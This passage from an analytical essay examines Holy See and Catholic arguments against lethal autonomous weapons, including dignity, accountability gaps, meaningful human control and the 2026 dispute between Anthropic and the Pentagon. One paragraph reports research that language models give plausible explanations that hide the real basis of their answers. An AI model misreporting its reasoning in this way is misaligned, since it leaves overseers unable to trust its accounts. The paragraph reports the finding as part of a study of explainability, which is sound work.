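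One reason for this rule is human dignity. Every person has a worth that does not depend on what he has done or which side he fights for, so anyone who kills him must at least recognise him as a person. An algorithm compares measurements with a stored description without recognising the person, so a man who dies because the two match has been treated as data. Owuamanam finds the same objection in the encyclical and extends it to humanitarian work, where a database can reduce a refugee to a record.

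This argument would hold however well a weapon performed. A weapon that identified enemy soldiers without error would still be matching data, and it would probably need more data about each soldier to reach that accuracy.

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has questioned whether dignity sets autonomous weapons apart from other weapons. A shell fired by a conscript who has never heard of his victim kills as anonymously as a robot does. Recognizing someone as a person does not guarantee respect either, since a torturer knows that his victim is a person, and that knowledge is part of his cruelty.

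The best reply is that the killing is wrong because of how the killers reached their decision, whatever the victim experiences. Suppose two prisoners receive the same correct sentence, one from a judge who has read the file and the other from a program whose output a clerk stamps. The second prisoner has a complaint that the first does not. The comparison is imperfect because a court hears the accused, while an army does not hear the enemy before it fires. An enemy soldier can demand only that somebody consider whether he has to die.

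Human killing sometimes fails this test too. An officer who orders a barrage without thinking about who is under it has treated people as targets on a grid. The appeal to dignity is therefore an objection to all careless killing, and it separates machines from people less sharply than the papal sentence does. The Holy See has at least applied its concern to simpler weapons. On 24 October 2025, the Holy See Mission (2025) in New York condemned anti-personnel mines, which anyone can set off by accident, and said the same concern applied to every weapon without meaningful human control.

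### A cheaper war

Tomasi accepted in 2014 that governments may legitimately protect their own troops. But he argued that if one side suffers no casualties and hears no "tales of horror", its leaders face less opposition at home to going to war, and an important check on hasty military action disappears. The deaths of eighteen American soldiers in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993 had this kind of political effect, and the United States withdrew its forces from Somalia within six months. War is permissible only as a last resort, so a weapon that makes governments quicker to go to war is dangerous even if every individual strike is lawful.

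Leo XIV took up this argument in paragraph 197 of the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), writing that weapons that are easier to deploy make war more "feasible" and less subject to human control, contrary to the principle of last resort. The mission's papers describe several ways this could happen. Small surveillance robots might cross a border during a period of tension and provoke a counter-attack. Leaders dazzled by fast machines might let the machines determine policy, until "the decider decides not to decide anymore". Saldi and Abi Ghanem also rejected the hope that robots would fight only robots. They wrote that armies look for the enemy's weak point, which is always human life, especially civilian life.

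Owuamanam argues that the loss of restraint is also unequal, because war becomes less sobering only for the side that owns the machines. He expects this advantage to be temporary. By his count, fewer than ten countries had armed drones in 2010, more than forty have them now, and over sixty-five non-state groups have some drone capability.

This argument depends on how governments and voters behave, so political evidence could weaken it, but better machines would not. A reliable, inexpensive robot removes more of the burden of war than an unreliable one, which makes the danger worse. The argument's weakness is that it has little to do with whether a human or a machine decides to kill. Remotely piloted aircraft protect their owner's troops just as well, even when a human chooses every target.

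Reducing the risk to soldiers can also be good. The philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser argued in 2010 that commanders have a duty not to expose their soldiers to unnecessary danger, which he saw as a reason to use remotely piloted aircraft. Fear of casualties can also prevent justified interventions. After Mogadishu, it was one reason the United States stayed out of Rwanda during the genocide of 1994. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons because they make fighting easier has to believe that this would lead governments into aggression or needless wars more often than into rescuing people.

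### "Today" and "ever"

In early 2026 a very different objection reached the American courts. Anthropic, a US company, supplied its AI model Claude to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted permission for any lawful use, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February), Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not say that machines must never decide to kill. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable. He came closest to the Holy See's argument when he wrote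 that, without proper oversight, the weapons could not be relied on for the critical judgement of professional troops, but even there his objection was that the safeguards "don't exist today".

The Catholic scholars filed their brief in support of Anthropic but described their own stance as "more strident", because it rests on principle while the company's rests on the current limits of the technology. Their agreement in 2026 might therefore not last. If tests showed that a new model made fewer targeting errors than trained soldiers and resisted tampering, Anthropic's stated reason would largely disappear, but the scholars' main reason would remain.

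The Pentagon's counter-argument was also about reliability, as it feared that a model with too many restrictions might shut down mid-operation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court found that fear reasonable and voted two to one to uphold the department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The month before, a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety.

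Much of the argument from prudence, like Anthropic's objection, depends on how well machines perform. If a machine could interpret rules and weigh harms as well as a good officer, only the claim that the judgement must be a person's own would remain. The argument from conscience depends partly on performance. If engineers built a machine that held its fire as often as a merciful soldier, just as many people would live, but on the Holy See's account the machine would still feel nothing for them. The argument from dignity does not depend on performance at all.

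A permanent objection to autonomous weapons also does more harm as the weapons improve. The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman warned in 2013 that a ban could deprive armies of weapons that would reduce harm to civilians. Suppose an enemy battery is shelling a town. The defenders can reply with artillery under human direction, which will probably kill twenty civilians near the guns, or with an autonomous weapon, which will probably kill two. If they refuse to use the autonomous weapon on principle, eighteen more civilians will probably die.

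A weapon can be accurate without being autonomous, because a person can choose the target and leave a guided missile to steer itself there. Letting the machine choose helps only when no person can identify the target in time, or when the enemy has jammed the radio link. Total harm also depends on how often governments attack. A weapon that halves the civilian deaths in each attack would still increase the total if governments attacked three times as often. Tomasi predicted that rivals would soon copy whatever the larger states developed. The mission also pointed to psychological harm, which a casualty count leaves out. It recalled the siren of the Stuka dive-bomber and the buzz of the V1 flying bomb, and argued that a robot permanently overhead, free to strike at any moment, could traumatise civilians while staying within the law.

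These replies reduce the number of hard cases, but in those that remain, the Holy See's principle means accepting some deaths that a machine could have prevented. The mission never says so plainly in its papers of 2015 and 2016. Catholic ethics contains other absolute rules that can mean accepting preventable harm, such as the rule against killing one innocent person to save several. But that rule protects the person it forbids anyone to kill. Here the enemy gunners may die in either case, and the harm falls on the civilians beside them. Catholics who work in security disagree on the subject. In *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) describes his two identities as on opposite sides of "a moral and spiritual battlefield".

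### An "outdated" theory and a duty that survives it

Leo XIV's encyclical seems to weaken part of this case. In paragraph 192 he calls just war theory "outdated" because people have used it too often to justify any kind of war. The argument from prudence depends on proportionality, one of that theory's central ideas. The scholars' brief, filed two months before he signed the encyclical, took its main argument directly from the theory's conditions for fighting justly.

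Leo rejects just war theory as a licence for war but keeps several of its restraints, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. His statement is "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". In a footnote he recalls that the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, allows military defence under rigorous conditions, and he warns against reading them so broadly that they excuse "preventive" attacks. One of those conditions is proportionality, meaning that a war must not cause graver evils than the one it removes. Another traditional condition, last resort, appears five paragraphs later in his own argument against AI weapons.

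The tradition also distinguishes between the decision to go to war, which is the subject of Leo's complaint, and the conduct of the fighting, which includes proportionality in a single attack. Humanitarian law binds armies to proportionality even if just war theory is abandoned. A country defending itself against an invasion still has to ask whether a strike on one truck is worth the lives around it. The Geneva diplomats can therefore base the argument from prudence on humanitarian law alone. Their mission had already complained in 2015 that "the theory of a just war" had sometimes served to justify immoral conflicts.

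Some philosophers would not accept such a clean separation. Jeff McMahan has argued that an aggressor's attacks can hardly ever be morally proportionate, because the military gain serves a wrongful cause and so cannot justify killing innocent people. If he is right, anyone who weighs a strike morally must first know whether the war is just. Leo's strict right of self-defence could settle that question, but it would then function as a theory of just war, even if it isn't called one.

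### What the papal sentence forbids

If people may kill in self-defence, Francis's statement cannot prohibit all killing. It forbids letting a machine make the decision, since a rifleman may lawfully shoot the same enemy soldier. Catholic teaching on self-defence helps to explain this distinction. Aquinas justified killing an attacker partly by the defender's intention to save a life. The mission made the same point in 2015 through the rule of double effect, which can permit an act with both good and bad consequences only if the person acting intends the good ones. A machine has no intentions, so any justification has to come from the people who used it.

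Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, has argued that people always make the decision, because someone has to program an autonomous weapon and someone has to choose to use it in a particular place. On this view the machine does not choose, so the papal sentence forbids something that never happens. Francis's distinction between a choice and a decision answers this objection to the wording, and Leo's later version avoids it by addressing people instead of machines.

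Schmitt's point doesn't settle how much a human decision can cover. Soldiers defending a ravine at night might have strong evidence that the civilians have left and that an attack is coming, and so set an automatic gun to fire at anyone who enters before dawn. They have a right to defend themselves, and in a sense they have already decided about everyone who will come. The Holy See would still forbid the gun. The ban it requested in November 2026 covers autonomous weapons that target people, and the wording that Catholic Culture quotes contains no exception for self-defence.

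The case for such strictness is that the gun will fire at whoever arrives, even though the soldiers' decision was about attackers. That may include a shepherd who ignored the evacuation or a deserter coming to surrender. A sentry might also fire on them, out of fear or in the dark, but he might see that one of them has his hands up.

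## Who answers when a weapon kills

If the automatic gun in the ravine kills a shepherd, his family will ask who is responsible. In a 2014 speech, reproduced in Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014), Archbishop Tomasi said that delegating decisions to kill to a machine "creates an accountability vacuum", which makes it impossible to hold anyone "sufficiently accountable" for violations of international law.

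Tomasi gave the argument a single sentence, but it has several steps:

1. When an attack breaks the law of war, some person has to answer for it.
2. People can fairly answer only for what they decided, or could have foreseen and prevented.
3. An autonomous weapon may kill someone whom no person chose and whose death no person could have foreseen.
4. The machine cannot answer for the death either.
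5. Therefore nobody can.

Archbishop Balestrero defended the fourth step in 2024, saying that autonomous weapons "cannot be considered as morally responsible entities", according to WFIN. Few people dispute that, and most of the disagreement is about the third step.

### A vacuum or an alibi

The Holy See's Geneva mission argued in its 2015 paper that people readily see whoever controls a weapon as responsible when it kills civilians, but that if the weapon is autonomous, the authority that sent it can blame a computer bug, a design fault or scrambled communications. The mission noted that lawyers already use technology as a "screen" in civilian cases. It feared that officials who felt safe from prosecution would find it easier to order targeted killings, and in 2016 it added that they might take less care to spare civilians.

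The mission answered with an old legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. Pope Boniface VIII included it among the rules of law he published in 1298. Under this maxim, a man who hires a killer is a murderer even though someone else fired the shot.

The maxim is hard to reconcile with Tomasi's vacuum. If it applies to machines, the commander who sent the weapon is responsible for what it does, even if he escapes punishment by pointing to a malfunction. The mission never quite chose between the two positions. In 2015 it warned of a loss of human responsibility or, at least, of "the obscuring of where true responsibility lies". A year later Archbishop Jurkovič spoke, in one sentence, of strategies for "concealing true responsibilities", which implies that someone is responsible, and of "a total lack of accountability".

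The Holy See's 2013 statement on remotely piloted drones also suggests that its main worry was evasion of responsibility. According to Just Security, the statement already raised concerns about accountability gaps and a lack of transparency. Human crews choose these drones' targets, so the gaps could not have come from a machine's choices.

The maxim was made for human agents and works badly when an agent exceeds his instructions. If a baker sends a driver to deliver bread and the driver robs a bank on the way, the baker is not a bank robber. A weapon that generates its own behaviour looks rather like that driver. But the mission also held that using a weapon nobody can completely control is immoral in itself. On that view, the commander is at fault for sending the weapon, as the baker would be for lending his van to a known robber.

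### Matthias, Sparrow and their critics

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the supposed vacuum of responsibility its usual name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that we hold the maker or user of a machine responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory is harder to predict and control, because its behaviour comes to depend on experience its makers never saw. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

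In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft would sometimes choose badly, and Sparrow thought blaming them for its choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander sent the aircraft but did not determine whom it would attack. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

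The comparison with grown children is doubtful. Parents are excused because their adult children can be held responsible for their own actions, and Sparrow's aircraft cannot. The aircraft is closer to a dangerous dog, whose owner is held responsible for what it does.

Other philosophers deny that the gap exists or that it matters much. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), argued that the real moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly among the people it endangers. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), pointed out that holding people responsible involves more than blame, because victims can also demand an explanation and a change in practice from people who never foresaw the harm.

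Matthias's premise about prediction is also weaker than it looks. Suppose tests show that a weapon misidentifies one target in fifty. Nobody can say which strike will go wrong, but an army planning 500 strikes should expect about ten mistakes. An official who approves the weapon knowing this cannot later call the mistakes unforeseeable. He may have a better excuse if the battlefield is very different from the tests and he had no reason to expect the difference.

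Criminal responsibility is harder to establish, because most war crimes require intent or something close to it. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military attributed the attack to human error, made worse by failures of equipment and procedure. It disciplined sixteen people but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that none of them had meant to hit a hospital. People made all the decisions in that case, and prosecutors would find it even harder to prove intent if a machine had picked the building.

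Criminal law therefore has a gap, even if the moral gap is doubtful. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state still owes compensation for violations by its armed forces, whatever weapon they used, but victims seldom have a court where they can claim it.

### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes the wrong person gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. She argued that the nearest operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, even though the operator may have had little control over what happened.

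One of Elish's cases was Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

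In a similar case in March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Investigators also found that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the car drove itself, and that its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge the company.

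An officer who has fifteen seconds to approve a strike based on a machine's score could end up in the same position as that driver. A rule that some human must always be responsible might even make this more likely, because the easiest way for an army to comply is to appoint someone to press the button. The philosopher John Danaher warned in 2016 that people's wish to punish someone for harm caused by a robot could lead them to blame a scapegoat.

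### A chain that reaches the engineers

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV extends responsibility well beyond the operator. His first criterion in paragraph 199 is an identifiable and verifiable chain of responsibility that reaches those who "design, train, authorize and employ" the systems. The first requirement of paragraph 200 is that people must be able to reconstruct a system's decisions. Leo also sets conditions on human control and the time it needs. In another passage of the encyclical, which Human Rights Watch quotes, he asks for clear responsibility "at every stage", from designers to those who rely on the systems for "concrete decisions". The USCCB guide for American Catholics summarizes this as "accountability to a human person with a clear chain of responsibility".

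This goes further than the mission's maxim, which places responsibility mainly on whoever gave the order. Dominique Lambert had already called for "traceability" and the strict identification of those responsible, but Leo names engineers and trainers as well as soldiers. He also requires the chain to be verifiable. An army could make the chain identifiable by putting names on an organisation chart, but verifying it requires evidence of what each person knew and did.

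Suppose a farmer and his son are driving a lorry loaded with steel irrigation pipes. A drone's recognition software labels the lorry a mobile rocket launcher, with a score of 0.91 out of 1. An operator approves the strike within fifteen seconds, and the farmer and his son die. Any of four people may be at fault, and an investigator would need different records for each.

| Person | Possible fault | Records an investigator would need |
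|---|---|---|
| Developer, who designs the software | Set the threshold for an alert too low, or hid the software's uncertainty from the operator | Test results for each type of vehicle, known errors, the reasons for the threshold, warnings to the army |
| Trainer, who builds the model from example images | Used almost no pictures of farm vehicles, or labelled them wrongly | The source of the images, the names of those who labelled them, known gaps, every version of the model |
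| Commander, who authorises the weapon's use | Sent it over farmland without reading the test results | The results he saw, his limits on area and time, what he knew about civilians, how he weighed the expected harm |
| Operator, who approves the strike | Overlooked a child visible in the cab | The exact image and score on the screen, the time available, any doubts she raised, whether she could refuse |

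With these records, an investigator could tell apart cases that look identical from the wreckage. If tests showed that the software confused pipes with rocket tubes and the developer told nobody, most of the blame belongs to the developer. If the developer did report it, but a ministry official cut the warning from the manual to save space, the blame shifts to the official. A commander who read the warning and sent the drone over farmland anyway knowingly risked farmers' lives. The operator is clearly at fault only if she had a fair chance to see that the lorry was harmless.

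The records might also show that all four acted reasonably. The family would then have an explanation and a claim against the state but no culprit, as happens after some industrial accidents. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called a related difficulty the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, each can truthfully say that his part was small. Involving more people makes it harder to scapegoat one of them, but it also gives each person more people to blame.

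Most of the entries in the table would have to exist months before the strike, because investigators cannot recover results from tests that nobody ran. Leo's criterion would therefore affect how armies buy and approve weapons at least as much as how they investigate deaths.

### What a log can prove

Reconstructing a decision can mean finding out what happened or why it happened. Logs are good for finding out what happened. An army can save the image, the model version, the score and the operator's response, each with a timestamp, and use digital signatures to expose later tampering. If engineers have kept the same model, they can rerun it on the same image and will usually get the same score, although some systems vary slightly between runs.

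Investigators of Herzberg's death did this kind of work with data from the Uber car. They found that the software had classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and had discarded its record of her movement whenever the label changed. They could identify the fault because it lay in a rule that programmers had written.

A learned model's score comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, not from a written rule that pipes are rocket tubes. Engineers can still remove the pipes from the image and run the model again. If the score drops from 0.91 to 0.20, the pipes mattered, but this doesn't show why the model gave them so much weight.

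Some explanations that seem more direct are unreliable. Engineers often use heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the result. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the internal numbers of trained models and found that some popular methods still produced much the same maps. Those maps could hardly have been explaining what the models had learned. Language models can describe their reasons in words, but Miles Turpin and colleagues found in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that these descriptions can mislead. When the correct answer to every example question was "A", the models chose "A" more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. Newer methods can trace some of a model's internal steps, but lawyers could still dispute what a partial trace shows.

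A court can often judge responsibility without knowing why the model made a mistake, just as it can ask whether the army tested a faulty fuse without a complete physical account of the fault. In the farmer's case, engineers could show the model a thousand pictures of lorries carrying pipes. If it mistook 300 of them for launchers, competent testing would have revealed the problem. The developer would have a much better defence if it mistook only one.

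Logs are less useful as evidence of human judgement. An entry recording approval at 14:03 looks the same whether the operator studied the image or pressed the button out of habit. A court can question the operator but not the model, and by then she has a strong incentive to remember being careful. The evidence may also be missing, because a drone that explodes on its target destroys any data it has not transmitted, and the data that survives usually belongs to the army under investigation.

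### A "faceless entity"

When no person can be held responsible, a legislator could try making the machine itself legally responsible. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving civilian robots the status of "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. States at the Geneva talks took the opposite view of weapons, agreeing in 2018, as one of their guiding principles, that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

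Leo rejected machine personhood in his October 2026 address to a meeting that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, helped organise. He warned that victims would face "a faceless entity". He also argued, as in his encyclical, that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from the inside what responsibility means.

That reason does not settle the legal question, because companies have no body or feelings either, and the law treats them as persons partly so that people can sue them. But a company normally has assets and directors. A weapon would have only the money that someone set aside for it, and its makers would have an incentive to set aside as little as possible and let it take the blame, which it could not dispute. Supporters of personhood might reply that a compensation fund could pay victims quickly, without proof of fault,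 but a state can create such a fund without declaring a weapon a person.

AFP's *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026) reported that Leo wanted responsibility for the actions of AI agents to rest clearly with the people who developed them. That would be too narrow for weapons, because a commander can misuse a well-made weapon by sending it into a crowded market. The encyclical's longer chain of responsibility includes the commander too.

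Even if machines are denied personhood, many victims of war would still face something close to a faceless entity, a foreign defence ministry with secret files. In his fifth consideration in the same address, Leo called for shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of responsibility, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm. To learn why the drone fired on the lorry, the farmer's family would need an independent investigator with the right to open the army's files.

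## What the Holy See's texts mean by human control

The army's files on the lorry would show that an operator had approved the strike within fifteen seconds. Whether she controlled it depends on what "control" means, and the Holy See has used about a dozen phrases for the idea since 2014. Its diplomats' early texts mostly described the weapon and where an army uses it, while the 2026 texts by Leo XIV and his diplomats mostly describe the person in charge.

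### Involvement, undefined

In May 2014 Archbishop Tomasi objected to "the absence of meaningful human involvement in lethal decision-making". He did not define "meaningful", and a few sentences later he asked for meaningful human "intervention", as if "involvement" and "intervention" meant the same thing.

The people who write the rules of an "ethical governor" in a sense take part in every attack it permits, but Tomasi did not count this as meaningful involvement. He required somebody to take part after the programmers had finished, though he did not say how long after. A commander who launches a weapon at dawn to hunt tanks until noon would meet that requirement, as would an operator who approves each shot. Tomasi also said that decisions over life and death call for compassion and insight, which suggests he meant involvement like the operator's, since the operator at least sees something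 of the target.

### Lethal weapons that can escape

His mission was more exact a year later. In a 2015 paper, which the Caritas in Veritate Foundation reprinted, it proposed banning weapons that can both kill and escape effective human control. The mission stressed that it objected to "the conjunction of potential lethality with a possible loss of effective control", not to autonomy as such. The ban would cover an armed drone that can pick targets outside its orders. It would not cover a bomb-disposal robot that teaches itself new movements but carries no weapon, or a gun turret that a soldier aims and fires by remote control.

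The mission added that automatic weapons could also escape control. In October 1944, the American submarine *Tang* fired a torpedo that circled back and sank the submarine. The torpedo had no software to choose a target, but it was lethal and outside the crew's control. Even a rifle can go off when dropped, so if every possible malfunction counts as a possible loss of control, the ban covers all weapons.

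The mission probably meant something narrower. It was worried about weapons that could leave their set limits "by [their] own initiative", which does not describe a weapon with a jammed rudder. Yet elsewhere in the paper it demanded "absolute human supervision" of any lethal system and wanted users to be certain that an armed robot would never do what they had forbidden. It then said that nobody can be this certain about software, because of logical limits that theorists of algorithms have found.

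Such limits exist, but the mission concluded too much from them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and later mathematicians extended his result to most questions about what programs do. Engineers can still prove that a particular program, written with the proof in mind, never does a particular thing, as they have for software that runs driverless metro trains in Paris. Sensors are a harder problem. A proof might show that a weapon never fires at anything it has labelled a bus, but not that it will label every bus correctly.

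### The three conditions of 2016

The mission gave its most precise account of control in its working paper of April 2016. Human control of a partly autonomous robot can be "significant", it wrote, if three conditions hold:

1. **Off switch.** A supervisor can disable the autonomous mode at any time.
2. **Known surroundings.** The robot works inside fixed boundaries, and its users know which people and objects are there and what is likely to happen.
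3. **Known behaviours.** Its users know everything the robot might do.

"Significant" almost certainly means the same as "meaningful" here. The French for "meaningful human control" is *contrôle humain significatif*, and the foundation's book uses both words. Dominique Lambert writes there of "appropriate or significant" supervision, and the editorial, by two diplomats, repeats his point with the word "meaningful".

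To show why boundaries are not enough, the mission gave the example of a robot sent to make repairs inside a nuclear power station. The perimeter is well marked, but a robot that can rewrite its own program is dangerous even without a weapon, because nobody knows what it will do inside.

Users can know a robot's behaviours without being able to predict each move. The mission saw no particular problem with an unarmed robot whose next action is uncertain, as long as people know its surroundings and the full range of its actions, and everything it might do is lawful and ethical. Lambert compares this to tossing a coin, where people know the two possible results but not which will occur. Knowing the range of actions is less reassuring when the robot is armed. The owners of a robotic patrol boat might know that it can warn an intruder, block its path or open fire, but which of these it does matters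 greatly to the crew of the other vessel.

The conditions also include almost nothing about the supervisor. He must be able to switch the weapon off, but the mission did not require him to be watching, to understand what he sees or to have time to react, so an inattentive supervisor would arguably satisfy the wording.

The mission also did not explain exactly what follows when a condition is not met. It wrote that an armed robot without supervision, or one in surroundings that people do not fully know, would probably raise serious legal and ethical problems. It applied this to robots with non-lethal weapons too, which the ban it had proposed a year earlier did not cover.

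### Lambert's four classes

In studies published in 2017, Lambert sorts robots by what people still do in four processes: programming the machine, piloting it from moment to moment, supervising the piloting, and guiding any learning. He calls the four resulting classes controlled, supervised, autonomous and innovative. He divides two of them into strong and weak forms, and "innovative" overlaps with both.

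| Class | Who pilots the robot | Can a person step in? | Do people control its programming and learning? | Innovative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | A person | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strongly supervised | The robot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weakly supervised | The robot | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weakly autonomous | The robot | No | Yes | No |
| Strongly autonomous | The robot | No | No | Yes |

A robot with strong supervision is under more human control than one with strong autonomy. The two forms of each class differ in their indirect supervision, the limits that people set in advance.

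Lambert holds that supervision must be at least strong to count as significant. Someone must be able to intervene, and people must also have controlled how the robot was programmed and what it learned. A stop button on a weapon that rewrites its own code is not enough, because the person holding the button does not know what the weapon will do.

This is close to the off switch and the known behaviours of 2016. Surroundings matter less in Lambert's scheme, where geographical limits are one form of indirect supervision but do not affect a robot's class. A strongly supervised weapon stays in that class whether it patrols an empty strait or a crowded port.

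In a discussion of innovative weapons, he also explains that "meaningful" control means "effective" control. "Effective" is also undefined, but the French *effectif* is a clue, since it usually means "actual" or "real" rather than "successful". In this sense, a commander has effective control if he actually exercises it, even if the attack fails.

### A gun, a munition and a drone

The 2016 conditions are easier to judge when applied to actual weapons. The first example is a warship's Phalanx gun in automatic mode on the open sea. The second is the Harpy, a munition that seeks out radars. The third is a drone that flies over a town looking for military vehicles, using recognition software trained on example images, while an operator watches by video and can call off an attack.

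| Weapon | Off switch | Known surroundings | Known behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun | Met: the crew can stop it | Roughly met: few objects are near, and radar shows most of them | Met: it follows fixed rules about speed and course |
| Radar-seeking munition | Failed: nobody can recall it | Failed: radars and people may move while it circles | Met: it dives into a radar that matches its list |
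| Drone over a town | Met only while the radio link works | Failed: thousands of people come and go | Failed: nobody can list every image it would mistake for a target |

The gun comes closest to meeting the condition, but unexpected things can happen even at sea. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and fired at the cloud, and some of its rounds hit the *Missouri*. The gun had followed its rules, but for a moment its surroundings contained something that looked like a target, with a friendly ship behind it. The gun would be further from meeting the condition close to a coast, with fishing boats and airliners nearby.

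The Harpy shows how much the early texts differ. It does not learn, so in Lambert's terms it is weakly autonomous and not innovative, and the editorial's suggested ban would not cover it. It may not even be a robot by Lambert's definition, which excludes machines that nobody can recover after use, such as cruise missiles, because a Harpy destroys itself when it attacks. How the 2015 proposal applies to it depends on what "escape" means, since a Harpy never departs from its orders, but nobody can change them after launch. It plainly fails the 2016 conditions, because an enemy might park the target radar beside a clinic an hour after launch and no one could call the munition back.

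The drone raises the question of how finely to describe a "behaviour", which neither Lambert nor the mission settled. On a coarse description, the drone can only attack or not attack, and everyone knows both behaviours. On a finer one, it can attack a rocket launcher, a lorry full of irrigation pipes, or a school bus with a ladder on its roof, and nobody can complete the list. Every weapon passes if the coarse description is enough, but no system with learned recognition does if the finest is necessary.

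Lambert's question about who controls the learning does not help much here. Engineers may have chosen every training image and then frozen the software so that it learns nothing more in use. People have then controlled the drone's programming and its learning, so it is not innovative in his sense, but it can still respond to an unfamiliar image in a way nobody expected. Lambert accepts that people may know a robot's behaviours only statistically, and an army could estimate an error rate from tests, but the estimate is reliable only if the test conditions resemble those in the town.

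"Known" is just as hard to apply to the surroundings. The mission wrote that the environment must be "perfectly circumscribed and known", including the people and goods in it. Users need to know only the likely events, but the mission made no similar allowance for people. Read strictly, the condition excludes almost any battlefield, because soldiers hide and civilians flee or come home to feed their animals. An army that knew where every person in a district was would have little need for a weapon that searches for targets. According to the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what they strike.

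There is good reason to demand more knowledge from the commander of a Harpy than from an artillery commander. The Harpy's commander makes his last decision at launch, perhaps hours before the strike, so what he knows then has to cover everything that might happen later. An artillery commander decides on a particular target with the information he has at that time, and he can hold fire if a bus appears. This is not a reason to demand perfect knowledge, since the law permits some artillery fire even though gunners do not know everyone in a village.

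A looser reading would require only as much knowledge as an army can reasonably get. The ship's gun would easily meet this condition, and the drone might meet it if used over an industrial estate that observers had watched for days. But the condition would become a matter of degree, and armies would disagree about how many days were enough. The mission did not choose between the readings.

### Supervision, oversight and "proper" control

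Later diplomats wrote more about decisions and less about weapons, as Archbishop Jurkovič did in the 2018 speech that Glatz quotes. In 2021, after reports of swarms of small "kamikaze" drones, the Holy See said it was critical to maintain "meaningful human control over weapon ...", according to the Catholic News Agency.

Monsignor Putzer's three adjectives that December, "adequate, meaningful, and consistent", fall between the old approach and the new, judging by the explanations Zengarini reports. "Consistent" describes the weapon and restates the 2015 test more briefly. "Meaningful" describes people's attitudes. "Adequate" depends on whether the weapon's use turns out to be ethical and lawful, so it gives an army little practical guidance. To decide whether two operators are adequate for ten drones, for example, the army would first have to know whether their attacks will be lawful.

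In *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the legal scholar Diego Mauri examines the Holy See's diplomatic statements and doctrinal teaching together and judges them by the Martens Clause, to which Putzer had linked the word "meaningful". The clause appeals to public conscience, which may explain why "meaningful", an adjective about attitudes, entered a legal negotiation, but a weapons designer cannot work out from the clause what to build.

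In 2024 the terms became looser still. *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (Merlo, 2024) reports that in March Archbishop Balestrero stressed that human beings must stay in control of decision-making. In April the Holy See's New York mission expressed concern about autonomous weapons that lack "the appropriate human control". The phrase implies that some autonomous weapons might have such control. In Lambert's terms, a weapon with strict limits in its program could have it, but the delegate did not say what control would be appropriate.

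At the G7 that June, Francis asked for "ever greater and proper human control" as a first step towards a ban. "Ever greater" means that control must increase, but it sets no minimum. A government that raised the time for approving a strike from ten seconds to twelve could claim to have complied. Any minimum would have to come from the word "proper", which Francis did not explain, though he could hardly have listed technical conditions in so short a passage.

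In his August speech, *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero, Permanent Observer to the United Nations*, Balestrero (2024) welcomed the references to "appropriate control" and "human judgement" in the rolling text but asked for "more clarity and common understanding" of both. He also quoted the pope on "proper" control without defining it. He did not mention the mission's own 2016 conditions, which would have given delegates something to discuss. He did support the chair's plan to analyse the functions and technology of autonomous weapons.

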